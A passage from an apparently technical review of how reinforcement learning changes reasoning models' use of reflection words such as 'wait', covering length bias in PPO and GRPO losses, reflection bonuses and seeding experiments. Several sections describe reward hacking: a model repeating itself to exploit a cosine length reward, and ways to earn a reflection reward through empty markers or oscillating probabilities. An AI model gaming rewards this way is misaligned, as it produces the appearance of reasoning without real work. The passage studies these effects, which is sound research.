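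For a long response, these credits add up to about R/(1 − λ), whatever the length. With the common setting of λ = 0.95, that is 20R. If the code then divides by the number of tokens T, the loss is approximately

−R / (T(1 − λ))

plus an error term from the value model. Suppose a wrong answer has R = −0.5. The loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens but only 0.001 at 10,000, so a longer failure looks better. For correct answers, the formula favours shorter ones. With λ = 1 the main term no longer depends on length, although errors in the value model then matter much more.

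The dependence on length comes from the division by T, although Fatemi and colleagues present it as a property of PPO. Without that division, the main term would be the same for short and long responses. The bias is therefore much the same as the one Liu and colleagues found in open-source PPO code.

To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in many attempts. Every response received a reward of −0.5. As training went on, responses grew longer and the loss fell. Because no response earned more than another, a benefit from checking cannot explain the growth.

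The experiment is less conclusive about the proposed cause. The formula divides by length, so the measured loss would fall if responses became longer for any reason, and its correlation with length does not show that one caused the other. Repeating the run with a fixed divisor would have been a better test.

GRPO behaves differently on such problems because the responses in an equally wrong group all have zero advantage. When Fatemi and colleagues tried GRPO on unsolvable problems, the loss from the rewards stayed at zero, and only the KL penalty still influenced the model. The shortest responses then became much shorter. PPO may therefore lengthen responses to problems that give GRPO no reward signal.

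### What happened to the markers

Nohara and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, since they changed only how the loss averages over tokens. But they measured length and accuracy, and neither they nor the other comparisons of losses report marker rates. A length bias very probably raises the number of markers in some runs, but whether it raises the rate per token is untested.

The available evidence on "wait" comes from models trained with different losses. The zero-RL models that Kou and colleagues examined include some from SimpleRL-Zoo, which Zeng and colleagues trained with GRPO, and some from Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO. Both projects include a model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among the models whose published accuracy Kou and colleagues could reproduce, "wait" was almost absent under either loss.

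This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the projects also differed in data and settings, and a run described as GRPO may not divide by each response's length. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a clearer example of length normalization, since Liu and colleagues found the division in its code. Its models still almost never write "wait", so length normalization was evidently not enough to produce the marker.

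These models all started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait", so we can't tell from them whether length normalization would make an existing habit more frequent. Olmo 3 already had the habit, and both its count and its rate of "wait" rose. A length bias could raise the average rate indirectly by producing more long, failing responses, if those had an especially high rate of "wait". But loops that ran into the token limit did not cause the rise at step 400, because it was at least as large among finished responses.

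Long wrong answers that do finish could still contribute to the increase in markers. Testing this would require taking a base model that already writes "wait", training it separately with each kind of averaging, and comparing the marker rate in correct and wrong answers to the same questions. If the length bias matters, normalization should make "wait" more frequent mainly near the end of wrong answers, where the model writes it instead of stopping.

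## What happens when the reward itself pays for reflection?

The effect of a reflection bonus depends on what it rewards. Some designs count markers such as "wait", which a simple program can do. Others use a second language model to grade the reflection, or test whether reflecting made the right answer more likely. A reward for length can also affect reflection indirectly, since both careful checking and empty repetition make a response longer.

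### How a small bonus can dominate training

Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, using 0, 1, 2 and 3 markers. A correct answer earns 1, and each marker adds 0.05.

| Markers | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage without division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.45 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 1.10 | +0.45 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 1.15 | +1.34 | +0.075 |

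The rewards differ by at most 0.15, but GRPO divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.056. The resulting advantages are as large as those that normally separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't solve the problem. If each marker earns b and response i contains mᵢ markers, then in a group of equally correct responses

A_i = (b·mᵢ − b·m̄) / (b·σ_m) = (mᵢ − m̄) / σ_m

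where m̄ and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of the marker counts. The b cancels out, so a bonus of 0.0005 would have almost the same effect as one of 0.05. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only for very small bonuses.) Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so under that method a smaller bonus does have a smaller effect.

The advantages are also the same if all four answers are wrong, so training favours the wrong answer with the most markers. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, correctness matters much more than the number of markers. If the two correct answers have 0 and 1 markers and the two wrong ones have 2 and 3, the advantages are +0.94, +1.05, −1.05 and −0.94. A bonus therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Without the bonus, the model would learn nothing from these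 questions, as happened with nearly half the groups in the mathematics and programming run described in *SRPO*.

### Paying for marker density

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, introduced a reward based on markers because a length reward had removed too many of them. They wanted shorter answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model fine-tuned on R1's traces. At first they trained it with GRPO, a reward for correctness and a reward for brevity. For a correct response, the brevity reward was

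λ = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. The model could earn more by leaving out its checks, and on easy problems it did. On GSM8K, responses shrank to less than a third of their original length and markers became rare. In one example, the model planned its solution in 103 tokens without any reflection and made a mistake.

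To prevent this, Deng and colleagues added a penalty for responses with few markers:

R_reflect = min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of markers per token, counting "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". D₀.₂ is the density that separates the lowest fifth of training responses from the rest, which was one marker per 225 tokens. A response with half that density loses 0.5 from its reward, and one with no markers loses 1, as much as a correct answer adds. Markers above the threshold don't increase the reward, and markers close together count as one, so writing "wait, wait" doesn't help. Deng and colleagues also stopped rewarding wrong answers for being short.

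The table gives the marker rate per 1,000 tokens, calculated from the average distance between markers, followed by accuracy.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5; 91.7% | 9.3; 92.0% | 11.8; 48.3% |
| Reward for correctness only | 10.3; 92.9% | 9.3; 93.4% | 12.2; 50.4% |
| Correctness and brevity | 1.2; 86.0% | 7.8; 88.4% | 10.1; 50.0% |
| Correctness, revised brevity reward and marker penalty | 7.1; 92.7% | 8.4; 92.8% | 11.6; 54.6% |

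Marker rates and accuracy were both higher with the penalty than with the original brevity reward alone. But marker rates were still lower than the untrained model's on all three tests, so the penalty only made the drop in markers smaller.

The last two rows also differ in their brevity rewards, but a separate comparison used the revised brevity reward in both runs. Average accuracy over five test sets was 77.4% without the penalty and 82.1% with it. Responses were 72% of their original length with the penalty and 51% without it, so some of the improvement may have come from keeping more of the working, whether or not it included reflection.

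Asking for more markers did not improve accuracy further. Deng and colleagues tried a stricter threshold of one marker per 157 tokens with the original brevity reward. Average length rose from 84% to 97% of the untrained model's, while accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%. With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.2%. They conclude that the reward works by discouraging answers with no reflection, and that encouraging as much reflection as possible would not help.

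### Grading the reflection

A judge can distinguish a real check from an empty "let me check". Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, developed a method called RLERR, in which a strong language model such as GPT-4o scores the reflection in each response from 0 to 10. It applies five principles:

1. **Truthfulness:** the reflection correctly judges whether the earlier step was right.
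2. **Constructiveness:** it offers a valid correction or a specific next step.
3. **Specificity:** it identifies exactly where the error is.
4. **Substantiveness:** it involves a thorough check, such as deriving a formula again.
5. **Information gain:** it breaks a loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

If the model calls a correct step wrong, or a wrong step correct, its reflection scores at most 2, however long it is. Writing "Let me check" and repeating the same faulty reasoning scores 3 to 5, while finding and fixing an error scores 6 to 8. Verifying an answer by a different method can score 9 or 10. A model with no errors to fix can still score highly this way, so the scale encourages it to verify even correct answers.

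Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned two models to critique their own answers, then applied RLERR. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 61.7% to 65.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 47.3% to 50.7% for the smaller DeepScaleR. When they trained DeepScaleR with a reward for only correctness or only reflection, its accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled at about 42–44%. With both rewards, it peaked near 49%.

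The 7B model's corrections also improved. Another model had solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the 7B model's corrections raised this to 33.3% before RLERR and 50.0% after. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 33.3% and 50.0% is five problems.

It is harder to tell what happened to the markers. Wang and colleagues report an "effective reflection ratio" (ERR), the share of all reflection keywords that appear in correct responses. If every response had the same number of keywords, this ratio would simply equal accuracy. It can therefore rise without any change in how the model reflects. Comparing it with accuracy is more informative:

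keywords per correct response / keywords per wrong response = [ERR / (1 − ERR)] × [(1 − accuracy) / accuracy]

For the 7B model on AIME 2024, RLERR raised the ratio from 0.38 to 0.50 and accuracy from 60.2% to 63.1%. If both figures cover the same responses, the average wrong answer had about 2.5 times as many keywords as the average correct one before RLERR and 1.7 times as many after. The distribution of keywords changed, but we can't tell from these figures whether the total rose or fell.

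*RE-Searcher* (2025) used a reward from a judge to train a search agent to recognize whether the information it retrieved matched its goal. Without this reward, the agent's reflection score stayed around 0.5, close to random guessing, and it answered fewer questions correctly.

### Paying for what reflection achieves

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, designed a reward for creative writing, where there is no single correct answer. They divide the model's reasoning into steps and measure how probable the model finds a reference response after each one. A step counts as productive if it contains a marker such as "wait" or "but" and makes the reference response more probable. The reflection reward is

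R_self = tanh(N/τ)

where N is the number of productive steps and τ controls how quickly the reward levels off. If τ is 2, one productive step earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96, so further steps add very little.

The reward doesn't depend on how much the probability of the reference response rises, which is meant to stop the model from exploiting random fluctuations. But the model can still earn the reward without useful reflection. Adding "but" to a step that would have helped anyway makes the step count toward the reward. The model can also earn the reward by lowering the probability and then raising it again. Suppose the log-probability of the reference response goes from −50 to −60, back to −50, down to −60 and up to −50 again. Both increases can count as productive, although the reasoning has made no overall progress.

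Jiang and colleagues combine the reflection reward with a second reward, which compares responses in a group by how probable each makes the reference. Qwen3-8B scored 71.92 on Creative Writing V3 before reinforcement learning, 68.56 after training with the reflection reward alone, and 72.89 after training with both. With the reflection reward alone, one other writing score also fell below its starting value, while two rose above theirs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewarding the process alone encourages superficial overthinking.

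For questions with definite answers, a program can compare the model's answers before and after reflection. Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) did this with models that reason about images. Their method, *SRPO*, shares its name with the mathematics and programming run but is a different project. The model writes a solution, a reflection and a second solution. Leaving aside smaller rewards for format and length, the possible outcomes earn:

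| First solution | Second solution | Reward for first solution | Reward for reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reflection reward is twice as large when the model fixes a mistake as when it is right both times. Being right from the start brings a higher total reward only because the first solution is rewarded separately.

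The 7B version of this model averaged 53.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the reward for the reflection's effect lowered the average to 52.0, and removing the earlier fine-tuning on reflection examples lowered it to 51.2. Responses were longer than under ordinary GRPO, but Wan and colleagues did not report marker rates.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, show mathematically how a reward for improvement can encourage mistakes. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, ρ the chance that reflection repairs a wrong answer, and δ the chance that it spoils a correct one. The average improvement is

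ρ − (ρ + δ)a

If reflection corrects 30% of wrong first answers (ρ = 0.3) and changes 10% of correct ones to wrong (δ = 0.1), it raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when half the first answers are correct, but lowers it by 2 points when 80% are correct. A reward based only on improvement would therefore be higher for the model with the worse first answers.

An ordinary outcome reward has a milder version of the same problem. Final accuracy is ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a, so in this example each extra point of first-answer accuracy adds only 0.6 points to final accuracy. Lin and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they trained a video model with an outcome reward. On the Video-MME benchmark, the effect of reflection changed from −0.3 to +0.5 points, while first-answer accuracy hardly moved, from 60.4% to 60.3%. When they rewarded first answers separately and added other protections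 for them, average accuracy over three benchmarks was higher than under the outcome reward, by 4.1 points for first answers and 3.7 points for final answers.

Other researchers have tried to avoid rewarding unnecessary reflection. *M3-AD* (2026), a paper on finding defects in industrial products, penalizes the model for reflection that does not improve its answer, and more heavily for reflection that spoils a correct one. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), the model reflects only after a failed attempt, and the reflection is rewarded only if the next attempt succeeds. *REIN* (2026) and *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) reward a model for correctly judging whether its own work was right. *Closing the Reflection Gap* notes that such a bonus can slightly reduce task accuracy, so it shrinks the bonus as training continues.

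A badly chosen reward can also make a model reflect too little. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that creates an image, inspects it and decides whether to revise it. The researchers added a bonus for stopping at a correct image and a penalty for editing a correct one. This gave stopping a higher expected reward than editing, even when the image was as likely to be wrong as right. The model's accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and of its 116 final failures, 112 were incorrect images that it had accepted.

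### Paying for length

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied rewards that depend on response length. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on traces from an early version of QwQ-32B. When the reward was simply 1 for a correct answer, the fine-tuned model's responses grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

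Yeo and colleagues then introduced a "cosine reward" that changes smoothly with length. Correct answers get a higher reward if they are short, and wrong answers get a smaller penalty if they are long, which encourages the model to think longer about problems it can't yet solve. Length normalization can produce the same pattern unintentionally. The cosine reward made length more stable and improved accuracy. When they instead gave longer correct answers a higher reward, length grew very rapidly.

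With enough training, the model learned to exploit even the cosine reward by repeating itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions, while it used "alternatively," less often. A reward for length can therefore produce longer answers with fewer of some reflection markers. A penalty for repeated phrases shortened responses and improved results on other tests.

In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues lowered PPO's discount factor for the correctness reward. Like the setting λ, this factor gives tokens less credit the further they are from the reward. With the lower factor, the model switched approaches more often, which they estimated by counting "alternatively,". The reward gave no bonus for using that word. The model also gave up quickly on approaches that did not lead straight to an answer, and its performance declined.

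### How much can a bonus explain?

A reflection bonus can't explain the best-known increases in markers, because neither R1-Zero nor the zero-RL version of Olmo 3 was trained with one. Kou and colleagues found a smaller increase in Xiaomi's MiMo, from 4.95 to 6.62 uses per 1,000 tokens, during zero-RL, which they describe as rewarding only the final answer.

Reflective phrases can also become more common when the reward scores reasoning steps without rewarding particular words. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a learned model scored each step by its connection to the final result. Reflective phrases became more frequent as accuracy on MATH-500 rose. With two other step-scoring methods, their frequency barely grew and accuracy soon collapsed. This is weaker evidence than a rise under a pure outcome reward, since a learned scorer might happen to give reflective wording higher scores.

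Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly from its base model without a reflection bonus. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common.

None of these studies shows a marker rate rising under a reflection bonus while accuracy stays the same or falls. Deng and colleagues' experiments come closest to a direct test because they report both measures, but the marker rate and accuracy recovered together. Their stricter threshold made answers longer without making them more accurate, and Jiang and colleagues' reflection reward lowered two writing scores when used alone, but neither comparison includes marker rates.

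The GRPO calculation suggests that a fixed bonus per marker could easily produce more markers without better answers. The designs tested here instead include thresholds, caps, judges or checks on the result, often to prevent a model from earning the bonus with empty reflection. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a cruder bonus would do.

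## Why does reinforcement learning multiply a marker in some runs and erase it in others?

Reinforcement learning has very different effects on models that already write "wait". The rate of the word more than doubled in one model, barely changed in several others, and fell to zero in a small model that had learned it from a few hundred examples. Some runs with different outcomes started from the same base model, so the strength of the earlier habit can't fully explain the difference.

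### Where the word became more common

The largest measured rise is in the Olmo 3 zero-RL run. Kou and colleagues sampled answers from the base model and eight later checkpoints. The rate of "wait" started at 4.9 per 1,000 tokens, peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and was 12.4 in the released model, which comes from an unspecified later step. The fall at the end may be partly noise. Over six random seeds, the released model averaged 12.68 with a standard deviation of 1.55, while the base model's standard deviation was 0.17. The wide spread suggests that a few highly repetitive responses strongly influence the average.

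Much of the growth came after step 400, when the rate was 1.58 times the base model's. By step 1,900 it was about 3.5 times. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900 the model began to drop the comma after "Wait", and over the whole run sentences opening with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. Part of the late rise therefore seems to consist of short interjections.

The rise was steepest on easy problems. Among finished responses, the rate went from 4.62 to 17.10 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, from 5.49 to 9.78 on AMC 2023 and from 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME 2024, the hardest of the three. The AIME figures leave out many of the longest attempts, but the GSM8K result shows that the model can come to write "wait" more often even on easy questions.

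The next table adds the other runs in which reinforcement learning started from a model that already used the word. The rates cover all responses.

| Model | Training before reinforcement learning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, zero-RL | Base model only | 5.07 | 12.68 | 2.50 |
| MiMo-7B, zero-RL | Base model only | 4.95 | 6.62 | 1.34 |
| MiMo-7B | Fine-tuning on traces | 3.77 | 6.65 | 1.76 |
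| Phi-4 | Fine-tuning on traces | 1.56 | 2.58 | 1.65 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Fine-tuning on traces, then preference pairs | 3.86 | 4.52 | 1.17 |
| Light-R1-14B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 3.77 | 4.01 | 1.06 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Fine-tuning on traces, then preference pairs | 4.52 | 4.23 | 0.94 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning barely changes how often a fine-tuned model writes the word. That holds for both Olmo models but not for MiMo or Phi-4. MiMo's fine-tuned version started at a lower rate than its base model and rose more during reinforcement learning, and the two versions ended at almost the same rate. Xiaomi's training recipe may bring the rate to a certain level wherever it starts, but two endpoints are weak evidence for that.

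The two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models also differ in more than fine-tuning. According to counts from Ettinger and colleagues, mathematics made up only about 29% of the questions in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think. The rest covered code, instruction following and general chat, while the zero-RL run used mathematics alone. With fewer updates on mathematics, a model's mathematical phrasing might well stay closer to where it started. Olmo 3 Think also had little room to improve on MATH-500, where its accuracy went from 90.0% to 91.0%.

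### The same base model under another recipe

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the recipe, Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model themselves with GRPO for 400 steps, once without a KL penalty and once with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. They measured the results the same way as for the released run. The table gives the rate of "wait" as a multiple of the base model's rate.

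| Run | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 400, finished responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Olmo 3 zero-RL | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Without the penalty, the word's frequency fell by about a fifth across all responses (the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.76 to 0.87). Among finished responses it fell by only 7%, and the interval includes no change. Much of the overall fall therefore comes from truncated responses, which either became less common or contained the word less often.

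The result with the penalty is less clear. Kou and colleagues had decided in advance to call a run amplifying only if the whole interval was above 1.2, and not amplifying if the interval included 1 or ended below 1.2. The rate over all responses counted as not amplifying, but the interval for finished responses, 1.05 to 1.22, fit neither category, so they recorded the outcome as undetermined.

A KL penalty should help preserve an inherited habit because it keeps the model close to its starting point. The difference between the two runs is consistent with this, but the penalty was as weak as R1-Zero's. The intervals also account only for variation from sampling answers, so two training runs with identical settings might have differed just as much.

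These runs lasted 400 steps, and most of the marker's increase in the released run came after step 400. But the released run was already ahead at step 200, so the recipes' results had begun to diverge early.

### What differs between the recipes

The Olmo team published its recipe in detail, while Kou and colleagues describe theirs more briefly. The Olmo team also released Olmo 3.1, an improved version of the zero-RL model. Kou and colleagues measured the first version, judging by the model's name, so the table gives that version's token limit and treatment of truncated responses.

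| Item | Released Olmo 3 run | Runs by Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging of the loss | Over all tokens together | Not reported, probably the same |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | No | Not reported |
| Clipping limits | 20% down, 27.2% up | Not reported |
| KL penalty | None | None in one run, 0.001 in the other |
| Token limit | About 12,000 | Not reported |
| Truncated responses | Left out of the loss | Probably given no reward |
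| Questions | 13,314, from four collections | Probably the MATH training set |

The KL penalty can't explain why the word rose in one case and not in the other. Kou and colleagues say they got their contrasting result using GRPO without a KL penalty, and the released run had no penalty either.

The first row matters most for the length-bias explanation because the run with the clearest rise in "wait" lacked both of the features that Dr. GRPO removes. To avoid a length bias, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens together, so the released run did not use length normalization. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation.

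A little of the bias can remain with this kind of averaging, because a response's own tokens still count toward the total. Suppose eight responses have 1,000 tokens each, and a wrong one grows to 4,000. If the algorithm divides by the response's own length, the penalty on each of its tokens falls by 75%. If it divides by the group's total, which grows from 8,000 to 11,000, the penalty falls by 27%. The Olmo 3 run trained on 32 groups of eight at a time, and dividing by the total for all 256 responses would reduce the penalty by only about 1%. Ettinger and colleagues describe the divisor as the total for the batch, but their formula shows the total for one group.

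They also mention minor fixes to the loss calculation between the first version and Olmo 3.1, but don't describe them. Unless the first version contained a substantial error, length normalization can't have caused the rise in "wait" in this model.

How the loss worked in Kou and colleagues' runs is less certain. They used verl, an open-source training library, and *LongZero* (2026) describes verl's GRPO implementation as averaging over all tokens. Liu and colleagues had earlier found division by response length in verl's PPO code, so the averaging depends on the version and settings. If both recipes averaged over all tokens, length normalization can't explain the difference between them either.

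The treatment of truncated responses is a more promising candidate. The first version of Olmo 3 left them out of the loss, a technique from *DAPO*, so a response that ran past the length limit had no direct effect on the model, however bad it was. Ettinger and colleagues later found that responses were longer on average when the model did not train on truncated responses. Leaving them out is therefore also a length bias, though it doesn't come from dividing by length. Olmo 3.1 includes them in the loss.

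Ignoring truncated responses during training could raise the rate of "wait" as well as the response length, if those responses use "wait" unusually often. Suppose a group of eight responses has four that are correct, two that are wrong and two that are truncated and count as wrong. The six finished responses contain 5 uses per 1,000 tokens. The truncated ones each have 12,000 tokens and 120 uses, 60 more than they would have at that rate. With weights of +0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for wrong ones, the extra uses contribute 2 × 60 × (−0.5) = −60 to the push on "wait". Ignoring the truncated responses removes this downward push.

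This would remove a restraint on the use of "wait" but would not explain why its use increases. The rise at step 400 was also slightly larger among finished responses than among all responses. Counting "wait" in the Olmo 3.1 version would help show how much this matters, although that version also has a higher token limit.

The choice of questions may matter too. The Olmo team removed every question that the base model solved in all eight attempts. During training, it also discarded groups whose responses all earned the same reward and sampled others until the batch was full, so every step had a full set of informative comparisons. If Kou and colleagues trained on easier questions without this replacement, their model would have learned less from 400 steps than Olmo did. Rechecking might also change the result more often on harder questions.

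Clipping is a less likely cause, because raising its upper limit, as the Olmo team did, makes little difference to a word the model already writes often.

### A marker that fine-tuning added and reinforcement learning removed

Kou and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model that they had fine-tuned on traces with "Wait,". The version trained on 512 traces started at 7.52 uses per 1,000 tokens, and they predicted that reinforcement learning would raise the rate further.

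Instead, the word did not occur once in 3,066,514 tokens after 400 steps of GRPO, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

"Wait" could have vanished because it occurred in long responses, which became less common during training. 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training strongly favored shorter responses. Their average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767.

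Several further results count against this:

- In a version with only 64 seed traces, 18.5% of responses reached the limit. The rate still fell from 1.60 per 1,000 tokens to two uses in 2,523,676 tokens.
- In the original version, the rate among finished responses alone fell from 6.91 to zero.
- With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the rate among finished responses fell from 7.45 to below 0.01. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%, and the share of truncated responses fell only from 23.3% to 18.6%.

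Kou and colleagues had decided that, for the longer limit, they would conclude that training penalizes the marker itself if its rate among finished responses fell below a fifth of the original. It fell to about 0.03% of the original. But the reward depends only on the answer, so training can penalize a word only if responses that contain it do worse. The word may have caused the worse results, or it may have been part of a way of writing that was less successful for other reasons.

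The versions with a neutral word favour the second possibility. In one, "Next," replaced "Wait," in the same traces. Although "Next," doesn't suggest doubt, its rate fell to 12% of the original after reinforcement learning. But in the runs seeded with "Wait,", "Next," became 4.83 times as common while "wait" vanished.

Both results make sense if training drew the model back towards its own solution style, in which "Next," is an ordinary word and "wait" hardly occurs. The model lost little by returning to that style. Two runs from the same base model without seed traces reached 74.4% and 74.2%, close to the seeded model's 77.6%. With the longer limit, a model seeded with "Next," rose from 40.2% to 66.6%, close to the 68.2% of the model seeded with "Wait,". The model seeded with "Next," never wrote "wait" in 8,239,334 tokens.

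A habit learned from 512 examples may also be easier to lose than one learned from a large collection. DeepScaleR has the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base, but DeepSeek had fine-tuned its predecessor on a far larger set of R1's traces. DeepScaleR still wrote "wait" about four times per 1,000 tokens after reinforcement learning. This comparison is only suggestive, because the traces and training recipes also differ in other ways. Within the seeding experiment, the word disappeared whether the model had learned from 64 or 512 examples.

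### Why planted behaviours survived in another experiment

An earlier study got a more encouraging result by planting habits before training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown. Both base models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Even before PPO, Qwen checked results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama, according to labels from GPT-4o-mini.

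The researchers then supplied Llama with the missing behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write Countdown solutions with different combinations of four behaviours:

- **verification**, which means checking a result;
- **backtracking**, which means abandoning an approach that has failed;
- **subgoal setting**, which means breaking the task into smaller steps;
- **backward chaining**, which means working back from the target.

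After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with only wrong final solutions worked equally well, so Llama was not simply learning from correct answers. With control examples that had either an empty reasoning section or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, Llama reached only about 30–35%, which shows that longer responses did not help without useful content.

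When the examples contained all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more frequent during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking. Reinforcement learning discarded some planted habits both here and in the seeding experiment, so the two results differ in degree.

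One likely reason for the difference is that Gandhi and colleagues tracked behaviours, while Kou and colleagues tracked a word. Early in Qwen's training on Countdown, the model wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. A count of verbal checks would have fallen even though the model was still testing its attempts. Similarly, the seeded Qwen model may have kept checking after it stopped writing "wait", though its much shorter responses left less room for checking.

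The examples also differed. Claude's solutions showed failed attempts and changes of course, while the traces seeded with "Wait," were correct and complete. Kou and colleagues could replace or delete the word without changing the rest of the trace. If the word brought no extra checking, the outcome reward had nothing to reinforce.

Backtracking also helps more directly in Countdown than in most mathematics problems. The route to the target is often not obvious, and an attempt can be tested with a line of arithmetic, so trying and rejecting combinations is a large part of solving the puzzle. A model specialized in mathematics can solve many MATH problems by direct derivation. Llama had much to gain from the planted behaviours, whereas Qwen2.5-Math reached nearly the same accuracy with or without the planted word. The experiments also used different algorithms and model sizes, so these explanations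 are hard to separate.

### Competition between ways of writing

Reinforcement learning could multiply or erase a marker depending on whether the style of output that contains it becomes dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of open datasets. They then applied PPO, GRPO and expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own successful answers. The models consistently converged on one dominant kind of output and amplified patterns from their pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds of output even when trained on the same mixture.

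If a model can write solutions in several styles, a marker will spread when training favours the style that contains it and disappear when training favours another. Suppose a share q of the model's text is in a style that contains "wait" at a rate r, and the rest never contains the word. The overall rate is then q × r, so a shift towards that style can raise the overall rate to at most r.

If Olmo 3 went from 5.07 to 12.68 only by shifting toward a style with "wait" that the base model already had, at most 40% of the base model's text could have been in that style. That seems possible, but the style would also have to match the final model's wording. Forms other than "Wait," rose from about 0.6 to 7.9 per 1,000 tokens, so by the same reasoning, at most about 7% of the base model's text could have been in a matching style. Some of the rise may be a shift between existing styles, but training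 probably also changed how the model used the word.

The size effect in *Echo Chamber* is another reason to be cautious about the seeding experiment, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model given the same seed traces might settle on a different style.

Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team applied zero-RL to two early base models with different mid-training data. In the model whose data contained too little reasoning, responses did not become longer, and the model did not use backtracking or answer verification. Reasoning examples in mid-training therefore seem to have mattered for the growth of those behaviours, but they don't guarantee that "wait" will become more common.

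### Can training amplify a habit without useful rewards?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy even when the reward is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. The best-known work on this is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues. Kou and colleagues cite it as evidence that training with such rewards can amplify a base model's existing behaviours. If so, a marker might become more common without being useful.

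Under a random reward, a response that contains "wait" is as likely to receive a high score as a low one, so the average push on the word should be zero. One proposed explanation for how such a reward could still favour a word is that clipping favours patterns the model already tends to produce, an idea that *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) discusses.

This happens because clipping blocks updates asymmetrically. Once a token's probability has risen by 20% within a batch, only updates that lower it still apply, and once it has fallen by 20%, only updates that raise it do. For most tokens these effects can offset each other. But a probability that starts at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because no probability exceeds 1, so clipping can only block updates that lower it.

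This bias applies in full only to tokens with a starting probability above 1/1.2, or about 83%. It would favour "wait" where the model is already nearly certain to write it, perhaps in the middle of a chain of repetitions. At an ordinary point in a solution, where "wait" is one option among many, the bias would more likely strengthen whatever the model usually writes instead.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards also improve stronger Llama and QwQ models, so the effect may not be limited to Qwen's mathematics models. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* reports large gains with clipping switched off, but its rewards for format and length are not random, so that result doesn't directly test the proposed mechanism.

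Ettinger and colleagues, the Olmo team, repeated the test on their own base model by giving responses random scores of 0 or 1. Accuracy on their benchmarks stayed flat or declined. They take this as evidence that the base model had not memorized the benchmark questions, since random rewards might otherwise have drawn out the memorized answers. It also means that Olmo 3's improvement in mathematics depended on informative rewards. The rise in "wait" need not have depended on them, because a habit can spread without improving accuracy. Counting the word in the random-reward run would show whether the rise required informative rewards.

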